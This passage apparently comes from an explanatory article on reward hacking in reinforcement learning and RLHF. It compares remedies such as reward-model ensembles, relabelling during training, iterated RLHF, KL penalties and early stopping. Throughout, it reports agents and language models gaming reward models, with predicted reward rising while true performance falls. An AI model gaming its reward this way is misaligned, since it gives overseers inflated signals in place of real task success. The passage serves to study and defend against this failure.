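| Answer | Five ratings | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit of one model | 3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
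| Exploit of all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean still ranks the exploit that fools one model above the sound answer, while the two more cautious rules reverse that order. No rule helps when an exploit fools all five models.

In the experiments, ensembles did better than single reward models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best, but pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute. Taking the minimum of the members' ratings did worse than the other rules for combining them. The ratings also need a common zero point, which comparisons alone don't provide, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that keeps the ratings near zero.

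Some exploits survived in every ensemble. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for quality, and an assistant overused formulaic answers. All the ensemble members made similar mistakes in these cases.

Averaging more heuristics doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each heuristic's error has a shared part and an independent part, both with a variance of 1. The variance of the total error is 2 for one heuristic and 1.2 for the average of five, and it approaches 1 as more are added. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between the heuristics doesn't reveal the shared part. In chess, for example, five piece counts with slightly different weights would give similar scores, and none would account for an exposed king.

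Using several evaluators may only make training look smoother. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained to solve school mathematics problems with the judgements of several models as its reward. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. Liu and colleagues also found that an ensemble gave only a limited improvement over the trusted policy in the chatbot task.

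### Relabelling as the agent changes

Once an agent adopts an exploit, the exploit appears often in its games, so designers can use new samples of its play to correct the heuristic. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. They trained a reward model on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long, and collected new clips from the agent throughout training. The full version used 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 later. A program with access to the game score usually made the comparisons in place of a person.

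To test whether updating the reward model during training mattered, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it. The frozen model did not work significantly better than an updated one in any of the nine games. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the new agent found loopholes and its predicted reward rose as its score collapsed. The frozen model had learned from the first agent's behaviour, and the new agent could discover different tricks. They found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, although performance sometimes dropped temporarily when they kept updating the model.

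These results mostly show how well relabelling works when the answers are accurate. When people compared the clips, agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

Relabelling in separate rounds seems to give weaker protection. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds. At the start of each round, a larger reward model, which served as the true objective, labelled new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Over-optimisation decreased but remained after four rounds, and for most methods the gains shrank after three.

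Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, although training took more computation each round. Continuing from the previous round's policy often failed to undo early over-optimisation. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable but limited how much the policy could improve. The policy trained for 6,000 steps between reward model updates, which may have given it more time to exploit each reward model than the Atari agents had.

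A designer can combine remedies that address different failures. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues got better results from combining a KL penalty with an ensemble of reward models than with a single one.

| Remedy | What it needs | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPO | The true reward during training, and two policies | The agent does worse than one trained on the heuristic alone | The constraint has no force if the heuristic policy never succeeds |
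| Fading out | A true reward the agent can earn by the time the heuristic fades | The agent keeps pursuing the heuristic after it has learned the basics | Learning stalls if the true reward is still too rare |
| Potential-based shaping | The true reward, and zero potential at the end of each episode | The heuristic changes which policy is best | Learning may be slow, and flaws in the original reward remain |
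| Early stopping | Measurements of the true objective, or a limit on how far the heuristic can differ from it | The true result declines late in training | The agent may miss further improvement |
| Staying close to a trusted policy | An acceptable policy and an estimate of the correlation | The agent exploits situations the trusted policy rarely reaches | Much better strategies may be out of reach |
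| Pessimistic ensemble | Several heuristics with different errors | The agent exploits an error in one heuristic | The agent can exploit errors that all the heuristics share |
| Relabelling | Accurate judgements of the agent's recent behaviour | The agent discovers exploits during training | Exploits can develop between updates, and labellers can be wrong |
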